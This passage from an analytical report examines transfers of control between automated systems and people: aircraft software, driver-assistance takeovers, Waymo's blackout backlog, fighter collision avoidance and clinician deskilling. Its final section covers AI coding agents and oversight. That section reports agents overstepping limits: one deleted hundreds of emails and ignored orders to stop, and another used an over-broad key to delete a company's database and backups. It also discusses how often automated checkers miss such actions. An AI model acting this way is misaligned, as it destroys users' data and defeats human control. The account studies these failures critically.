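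The only signs that the software was acting were its effect on the aircraft and the turning of a wheel beside the pilots' seats. The Lion Air crew could not have looked the software up, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. A control column shook to warn them of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The same faulty sensor caused the stall warning and the alerts, but nothing in the cockpit showed that they were connected.

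Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and follow a known procedure to deal with it. In recommendations published in September 2019, the NTSB said that Boeing had tested this assumption by having its test pilots experience the nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the faulty sensor reading that would cause it or the other alerts that would come with it. The airline crews had to diagnose several symptoms at once. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had described the outcome as catastrophic.

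The Ethiopian crew knew about the software from the first accident and switched off the electric motor it used, as Boeing had by then instructed. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They restored power to the motor, the software acted again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

The NTSB recommended that Boeing and the US aviation regulator reassess such assumptions, taking into account all the alerts a real fault would produce, and that the regulator develop better methods for testing how pilots respond. Boeing changed the software so that it compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

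### When extra minutes do not help

Only the car crashes clearly fit the time condition described earlier, in which a takeover fails because people run out of time. The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes, the crew of the John S. McCain had about three, and the Lion Air pilots struggled with the software for several minutes. All three crews immediately noticed that something was wrong and acted.

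The crews lacked a correct explanation, and some of their actions made one harder to find. After the Air France co-pilot raised the nose, the crew had to interpret the effects of a stall as well as a loss of airspeed readings. After the sailor on the destroyer slowed one propeller, the ship's turn looked even more like a steering failure. Bainbridge had described the same confusion in plant operators. The "understanding" term in the time condition can therefore grow as time passes, and giving people more time will help only if they also receive information that could change their minds. On the destroyer, one spoken sentence saying that the other console had the steering would have been enough.

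### How far to trust accident reports

Investigators choose cases because something went badly wrong, so their reports leave out most of the transfers that went well. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the evening before it crashed. A different crew, with a third pilot behind them, switched off the electric motor and flew on safely to Jakarta. Comparing the two flights reveals more about what saves an aircraft than studying either alone, but investigators examined the first closely only because the second crashed. The BEA similarly looked at more than a dozen earlier flights on which Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and kept control.

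Crash counts don't supply the missing frequencies either. Ford has reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which it suspected that its driving automation was active, over more than half a billion miles of travel, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. That would be one crash in about 16 million miles if Ford knew about all of them. But Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. A carmaker that looks harder for crashes will also appear to have more of them. By the end of 2025, Ford's total had reached 35, while Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of those from all manufacturers. Tesla learns of most of its crashes from data that its cars transmit automatically, while Ford's data programmes were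 not designed to detect crashes.

Minor failures are even harder to count. Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, reports that drivers had filed about 2,000 complaints about Ford's system since 2021. Ford says only about three dozen involved a crash, and nine of those crashes happened in hands-free mode. The rest may include many transfers that nearly failed, but no investigator has reconstructed them the way the NTSB reconstructed the two fatal crashes.

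Hindsight is another problem, because a reader who knows where the Honda stood will find it easy to see. The NTSB concludes that both Ford drivers had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and start to avoid it, but the evidence is mixed. In San Antonio, the driver of a car ahead changed lanes just in time. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. Her car may also have hidden the Hyundai from the Ford's driver until late. Investigators could not establish when it moved aside, because the relevant module recorded only two seconds before the crash. Stopped cars on a fast road at night are rare, and the report itself cites a laboratory study in which people who briefly viewed road scenes missed 57% of obvious hazards when only one scene in a hundred contained one.

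The charge of hindsight is weaker when a company had evidence of the problem before the accident. Confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019, which The Wall Street Journal reviewed, show that some test drivers stopped paying attention or failed to respond to warnings to retake control. In an early trial that used a competitor's system, 80% of participants missed important cues when the system disengaged, according to Jacobs. Ford says it changed the displays and messages before launch and has found no sign of confusion since. Before their accidents, Boeing had the test pilot who needed ten seconds, and the drone's operators had a console that kept freezing.

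Investigators can also agree on the events and still disagree about the cause. Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 concentrated on the aircraft, and the NTSB and the BEA both objected that it included too little about the crew's performance. The NTSB's own conclusions vary in emphasis. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and the company's failings as contributing factors, but for the John S. McCain collision it named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause and the mistakes on the bridge as contributing factors. It could have described either accident the other way round. A count of "human error" across accident reports would therefore partly measure how investigators prefer to write their conclusions.

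Recorders capture the machine's side of a transfer better than the human's, and often miss parts of both. A log can show that the Philadelphia driver's eyes pointed forward even though she was probably looking at a phone. Pilots' remarks give some idea of what they believed, but people under pressure do not explain their reasoning aloud. In fatal accidents the best witnesses are often dead, and in San Antonio the surviving driver declined, through his lawyer, to speak to the NTSB.

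Despite these weaknesses, a single well-documented accident can disprove an assumption, such as Boeing's belief that pilots would quickly recognise and correct what the software was doing. It can also reveal a mechanism nobody had thought to test, such as a stall warning that stops when the stall gets worse. But it cannot establish whether a type of system makes travel safer overall. At the hearing on the Ford crashes, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said that hands-free systems are convenient but do not improve safety (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety*, 2026). Two crashes could not support that statement, but the NTSB report has better evidence in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which compared cars from two manufacturers with and without partial automation and found no lower crash rate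 in those that had it.

The same limit applies to the remedies. If Ford had let its cars brake for less certain detections, they might have slowed for the Honda, but they would also have braked more often for bridges and road signs. An investigation of two crashes does not measure how many collisions this unnecessary braking would cause.

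## Records from systems in everyday use

Cars, fleet operators and hospitals also record many transfers of authority that end without an accident. These records cover ordinary days, when no experimenter is observing how people react.

### Takeovers on public roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 driver-assistance systems. The researchers recorded some of the drives around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the rest. All the cars carried equipment based on openpilot, an open-source driving system, which either drove the car or only recorded while the factory system drove. About two-thirds of the takeovers involved factory systems. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the system disengaged to ten seconds after, with video of the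 road and data on speed, steering, pedals and the vehicle ahead.

In 60% of the clips, the takeover was routine because the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. Reviewers excluded these clips and unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, the two sets of labels agreed 79% of the time.

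Drivers who supervise a Level 2 system often take over without a request, so Wang and Zhou timed drivers' actions relative to the moment the system disengaged. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before that moment. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and it depends partly on each system's design, since pressing the brake usually switches the system off. The finding suggests that drivers usually started the transfer themselves, but it doesn't show that they acted well in advance. The dataset has no footage from a camera facing the driver, so it can't show when drivers noticed a problem or how long they took to understand it.

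### Why the margin keeps shrinking

When one car follows another, the time to collision is the gap between them divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds.

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Most takeovers were not close to a crash, however. Across all takeovers with a usable measurement, the median shortest time to collision fell from 12.8 seconds before disengagement to 8.7 seconds after it.

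Wang and Zhou explain the continued fall with a short formula:

change in time to collision per second = −1 + (gap × relative deceleration) / (closing speed)²

Relative deceleration is how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead. If neither vehicle brakes, the time to collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the relative deceleration exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, which in the example is 10² / 30, or 3.3 metres per second squared. A driver takes a moment to brake that hard. The table continues the example with a driver whose braking builds up evenly to 5 metres per second squared over one second and then stays there, while the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed.

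| Time since the driver began to brake | Closing speed | Gap | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10.0 m/s | 30.0 m | 3.0 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | 9.4 m/s | 25.1 m | 2.7 seconds |
| 1 second | 7.5 m/s | 20.8 m | 2.8 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 5.0 m/s | 17.7 m | 3.5 seconds |
| 2.5 seconds | 0 m/s | 15.2 m | No longer closing |

The time to collision starts to rise again after about two-thirds of a second, but the gap keeps shrinking until it is half its original size. This driver did nothing wrong but would still count among the 78.5%.

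These figures therefore do not show that taking over caused the danger. A closing gap is often the reason a driver takes over, and Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their data cannot show what would have happened if the system had stayed on. The comparison also makes a lower value likely, because if the time to collision is already falling when the system disengages, any delay in braking will produce a new minimum. People who had been driving by hand would probably show the same pattern when they braked for a slower vehicle, but the study has no such group, so we can't tell whether using the automation made drivers brake later.

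Most of these situations seem to have resolved quickly. Wang and Zhou estimate that in half of the 2,031 cases, the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or regained its earlier time to collision within 2.1 seconds, and in about three-quarters within five seconds. But they observed this recovery in only 1,021 cases. In 772 others, tracking of the vehicle ahead ended before they could observe a recovery, perhaps because the vehicle had left the lane or the sensors had failed to follow it.

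### When drivers step in

To find out what prompts a takeover, Wang and Zhou first modelled how people brake once they are in control. The model uses looming, here the closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of the time to collision. With speed in metres per second and the gap in metres, their fitted rule is:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

Doubling the looming doubles the braking, and doubling the speed increases braking by about two-thirds. The full model includes a delay of about a third of a second, some of which comes from the car and the recording equipment.

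The researchers then examined the period before each takeover. For each moment, they took the car's position and speed one second earlier and calculated how the modelled human would have driven during that second. Drivers were more likely to take over when the real car was closing faster, relative to the gap (a measure called looming), than the modelled human would have allowed. Each extra 0.01 per second of looming raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. This fits the idea that people step in when the car brakes later than they would.

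The measure is not much use as an alarm. A model using the closing speed and similar data ranked a moment just before a disengagement above an ordinary moment 75.6% of the time, and adding the measure raised this to 76.5%. With a threshold that gave false alarms in about 5% of the comparison periods, the model with the measure detected 48% of the disengagements, and 29% at least one second ahead.

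### The most dangerous takeovers

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers that showed signs of danger, such as a time to collision below two seconds, very hard braking or a car far from the centre of its lane. In 323 of them (43%), the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. A total of 122 involved a sharp bend, 107 a large or very close vehicle nearby, and 82 a vehicle that suddenly cut in. Some takeovers fell into more than one group. In the rapid-closing cases, the lowest time to collision after the takeover had a median of 2.5 seconds and was below two seconds in 40% of cases.

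In 97 of those 323 cases, the video shows a relevant vehicle ahead that is missing from the recorded sensor data, appears there late or doesn't match it. The Ford in Philadelphia also detected a stopped car too late. But Wang and Zhou could not see which vehicle a factory system had selected to follow, so the system may have had information that the recording lacks. They do not attribute these mismatches to any particular sensor or program.

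The percentages describe only the cases the researchers selected, and some of their thresholds were set to pick out the most extreme 2% of takeovers. A rate per kilometre cannot be calculated from the dataset because it leaves out the long stretches in which nobody took over. It also has no clips of drivers who should have intervened but did not, and were lucky. The volunteers may also be unusual, since most car owners do not fit recording equipment, and those who do are probably more interested in how the system behaves.

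Other collections cover some of what ADAS-TO leaves out. The MIT-AVT study, which Wang and Zhou use for comparison, followed 122 participants over 511,000 miles and recorded more than takeovers. *BATON* (2026) covers transfers of control from the driver to the car as well as from the car to the driver.

### Waymo's queue in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless cars contact remote agents for advice when it is unclear how to proceed. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents do not watch the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo told a US senator that its staff do not drive the cars remotely. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some staff could prompt a stopped car to move out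 of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had never done so outside training.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from an agent and waits for the reply before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited at junctions, some of them in the way of other traffic.

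Both sides later gave their accounts to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) filed first. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) contains the city's account, which the agency also submitted on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
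|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own buildings are losing power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
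| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew on its way to another fire |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about that car |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

While Waymo's stopped cars waited for the company's agents, the city's dispatchers struggled to reach Waymo by phone. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. they called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The phone delays made the backlog of cars worse for the city, because nobody could quickly tell Waymo which cars mattered most.

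Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because some stops happened in ordinary congestion, away from any dark signal.

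The full effect on the city is unknown. City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA believes the true number was higher, because staff put their work ahead of record-keeping. It also concedes that it cannot use its records to cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city's records showed at least four.

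### Software fault or management failure

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It has since created a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars receive the reason the signals are dark and send fewer requests for help. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

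Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

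The two explanations are compatible. A car that stops to send a request may be working as designed, as each of these cars apparently was, but somebody still has to decide how many can safely do so at once. The timeline supports Koopman on this point. Firefighters had to move a car more than two and a half hours before Waymo noticed an unusual number of requests, and Waymo took another 55 minutes to suspend service. Suspending service earlier would have kept more cars out of the affected area, but it would not have freed those already waiting. Waymo had also been warned about its hotline when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times during an emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

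In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written just after the blackout, Smith considered several possible causes, including a loss of wireless contact and poor systems for sorting and assigning requests. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered could have mattered as much as their speed. He also questioned whether a car counts as Level 4 if it stops in a live traffic lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not. A car that waits in a junction until a person answers is relying on that person as its fallback, and Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

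Waymo's software change lets the car decide more often, so it refers fewer cases to remote agents. This makes little difference to safety if agents almost always approved what the car already intended to do. But if they sometimes stopped it from pulling out in front of someone, the change gives up some protection at the junction to prevent a jam. Outsiders cannot check which is true, because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Agents can also be wrong. The report, which is openly critical of the industry, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information.

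### A machine that takes control and gives it back

In some versions of the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System can take control from the pilot and return it within seconds. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the system for pilots who lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus so closely on a target that they don't notice the ground. It entered service in 2014.

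The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It calculates the last moment when an automatic recovery would still clear the ground. If the pilot has not acted by then, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up, and returns control when the danger has passed.

Its developers set three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and would distrust or switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until almost any pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. A takeover request could not come this late, because a person would need time to respond.

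By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In one case, a student lost consciousness during a training flight and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly called on him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up, and the student regained consciousness in time to resume flying. The case became widely known through a cockpit video released in 2016.

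Each of these saves is better evidence than a typical clip in ADAS-TO, because it is much clearer what would have happened without the system. An unconscious pilot in a dive, seconds from the ground, would almost certainly have died. However, the count leaves out needless activations and does not show whether pilots take more risks because they know the system is there. The developers also stand to benefit from a high count.

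Several conditions make this transfer unusually easy. Mountains do not move, so the system can rely on a map, and there is nearly always free space above the aircraft. When the system returns control, the aircraft is no longer heading for the ground, even if the pilot is still confused. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, made the aircraft harder for the pilots to fly each time it acted. The task is harder in a car than in the F-16, because the obstacle may be a pedestrian who is about to change direction, and there may be no clear space to steer into.

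### Clinicians working without AI again

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for the loss of skill that Bainbridge had predicted. Doctors performing colonoscopies look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Their doctors then used it on some days but not others.

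The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to search unaided.

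The main objection is that AI may not have been the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compares. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients in the second period may have differed in other ways. Doctors may also have been busier. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and critics pointed out that tiredness or haste could have lowered detection. The researchers did not follow comparable centres without AI over the same months, so they could not distinguish a loss of skill from a general decline in detection.

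The examinations with AI strengthen this objection. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), also below the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. The AI may have made up for only part of the skill they had lost, but detection would also be lower both with and without AI if the second group of patients had fewer adenomas or if everyone was working faster. Comparing examinations with and without AI in the second period is fairer because the AI was assigned by date, but the difference of 2.9 points is small enough to be due to chance.

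Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may still have been able to find adenomas but looked less carefully because they were used to a box on the screen drawing their attention. If so, a reminder or a few days without AI might restore their attention, whereas lost skill would need retraining. A stronger study would introduce AI at different centres on randomly chosen dates and measure unaided detection at all of them throughout. Until then, the Polish result is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose, but it is a good reason to monitor their unaided performance.

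### What field records can and cannot show

Some of these events would be almost impossible to stage in an experiment. Researchers could not black out a third of a city with 829 driverless cars on its streets, and a test with ten cars and an alert operator would probably have gone well. Nor could they safely let a volunteer fall unconscious in a diving fighter. Records of daily use also show how common the easy cases are. Most takeovers in ADAS-TO happened because the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop, which a designer who had read only simulator studies might not guess.

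In everyday use, drivers choose when to use their automation, and they probably switch it off in bad weather or on roads where it has frightened them before. If takeovers look safe in these records, that may be partly because drivers avoided the most dangerous ones. When companies release an update in stages, they could remove some of this bias at little cost by randomly choosing which cars receive a new warning first and comparing them with cars still waiting for it.

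Outsiders also depend on what the owners of the records choose to release. Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops during the blackout was confidential, then disclosed it voluntarily. According to SFCTA, the company's representatives declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car, although it had published its worldwide figures two weeks earlier. The city still does not have the duration and location of each stop, which it would need to work out how often a waiting car was in the path of an ambulance or a fire engine.

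## AI agents and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can use tools to run code, search files or send email. It may work for minutes or hours on one instruction while a person supervises. Most of the evidence comes from programming. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions taken by agents that customers had built on the company's Claude models.

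### How authority passes to an agent and back

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a company's booking website. The instruction gives the agent authority over the task but rarely states the limits. Before running a command, the agent may show a permission prompt, which asks the programmer to allow or refuse that one action. It may also ask a clarifying question, such as whether old bookings must keep working. Both are referrals, because the agent keeps the rest of the task. The programmer can also interrupt to redirect the agent or take over the work. At the end, the programmer reviews the result and either sends it back or accepts it and becomes responsible for code they did not write and may not have read.

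The agent writes code faster than the programmer can read it. The programmer knows things that are not in the files, such as what the company has promised its customers, and has authority that the agent lacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. The agent did not ask the user, who could have said in a few words which job they meant.

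Vague consent also causes errors in software meant to catch such mistakes. Anthropic tested an automated checker on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the checker let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to the same article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so these rates do not prove that users were careless.

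Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval. People may be better placed to judge a plan than a command, since judging a plan depends on knowing what the work is for rather than exactly what a command will do. But the plans may also have been wrong more often than the commands.

To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests that attention faded, but unless the command's timing was randomized, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

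Anthropic also ran its automated checker on the same commands. The table follows from the published counts.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

The checker alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and the checker and testers together would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. However, they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and would probably have checked more carefully if their own database had been at stake. Anthropic also published these results to justify its decision in August 2026 to make "auto mode", in which the checker replaces most prompts, the default for several of its plans.

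Auto mode moves the authority to approve the agent's actions from the user to a second program. Many users had already given that authority to the agent itself. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Like Bainbridge's plant operator, the user then has to step into work they may not have been following, but they can usually take as long as they like to catch up.

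### Interruptions and clarifying questions

Most stretches of unsupervised work are short. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong.

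This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. More frequent interruptions also do not show that users interrupted in time.

Users' reasons for interrupting fit the idea that people have context the agent lacks. In 32% of interruptions, the user wanted to supply missing technical information or correct something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only about 14% look like strict takeovers, where the user had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves.

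The agent also stopped on its own, including to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), clarify a vague request (13%), get passwords or access (12%) or ask for approval (11%). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. That is roughly what a designer would want, although Anthropic cannot tell whether the agent asked at the right moments. Claude classified all these sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them to check.

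Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks done by agents inside the company involved at least one human intervention. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have needed, so the agents may have finished much sooner. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI concludes that agents still need considerable steering, but people may sometimes have intervened because they changed their minds, not because the agent needed help.

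By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. Stepping in once during a long task is a light burden for a researcher with one agent, but a researcher with four has to catch up on one job while the other three carry on, as a pilot does with a fleet of drones. Like Anthropic's, these figures are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check them.

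### More code than people can review

Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague can read before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company supplied internal records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

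By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. AI probably did not cause the whole increase. By comparing developers before and after they started using AI, and adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

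The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies the human review shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests before the target.

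| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The number of reviewers also rose by half, so each commented on only slightly more pull requests on average. He et al. likewise found that the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The extra work therefore went mainly into approvals that may have involved little reading. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

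Other studies have found more mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for much of it. Among people who ran many agents, the review rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in a fixed set of active projects. This group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference predates agents.

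In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, and that those from four of the five agents drew more comments. But at the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. Agents' pull requests may have been merged faster in open-source projects because the agents had narrower tasks, which are quicker to check.

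### What stable merge and revert rates show

The company's output doubled without an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If the thinner review had let through many changes that soon broke something, reverts should have become more common. Reasonably, He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reverts may also have failed to rise because human reviewers had never caught many of the faults that lead to them, or because automated reviewers now caught those faults.

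The merge rate is not very informative, because it is also high when a reviewer approves everything. Reverts count only cases where somebody noticed a fault and chose to undo the change. They miss security holes that nobody has found and code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. Developers may also repair a fault with a further change instead of a revert, and AI has made such changes easier to write. The estimated number of bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

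Those fixes might have dealt with old faults. He and colleagues checked whether developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the same project within one or two weeks of merging AI-written code, and found that they were not. But they could not tell whether a fix concerned the same file, and two weeks is too short for slow problems to appear. A better test would have experienced engineers search for faults in a random sample of merged changes, some with human review and some without, months after the merge.

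### An inbox and a database

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 messages. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her screenshots, in which she repeatedly orders the agent to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer hosting it.

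Yue's likely explanation, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, is that the larger inbox filled the agent's working memory, so the program condensed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction. If so, the limit on the agent's authority was only a sentence in a conversation that the agent no longer had in full. Weeks of success on a small inbox were little evidence of how the agent would handle a large one. She then could not take authority back, because her orders to stop were also messages, which worked only if the agent acted on them.

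The second case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's main database and its backups in nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running a Claude model. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it was working in a separate test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to solve the problem itself, using an access key created for a limited purpose but that allowed far more.

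The key made it possible for the agent to delete the database, but nobody had authorized it to do so. The hosting service did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were stored in the same place as the data. Customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars. Crane blamed the way the industry connects agents to live systems more than this agent. The agent later stated that it had acted on unchecked assumptions, but a language model's explanation of its past actions is not reliable evidence of why it took them.

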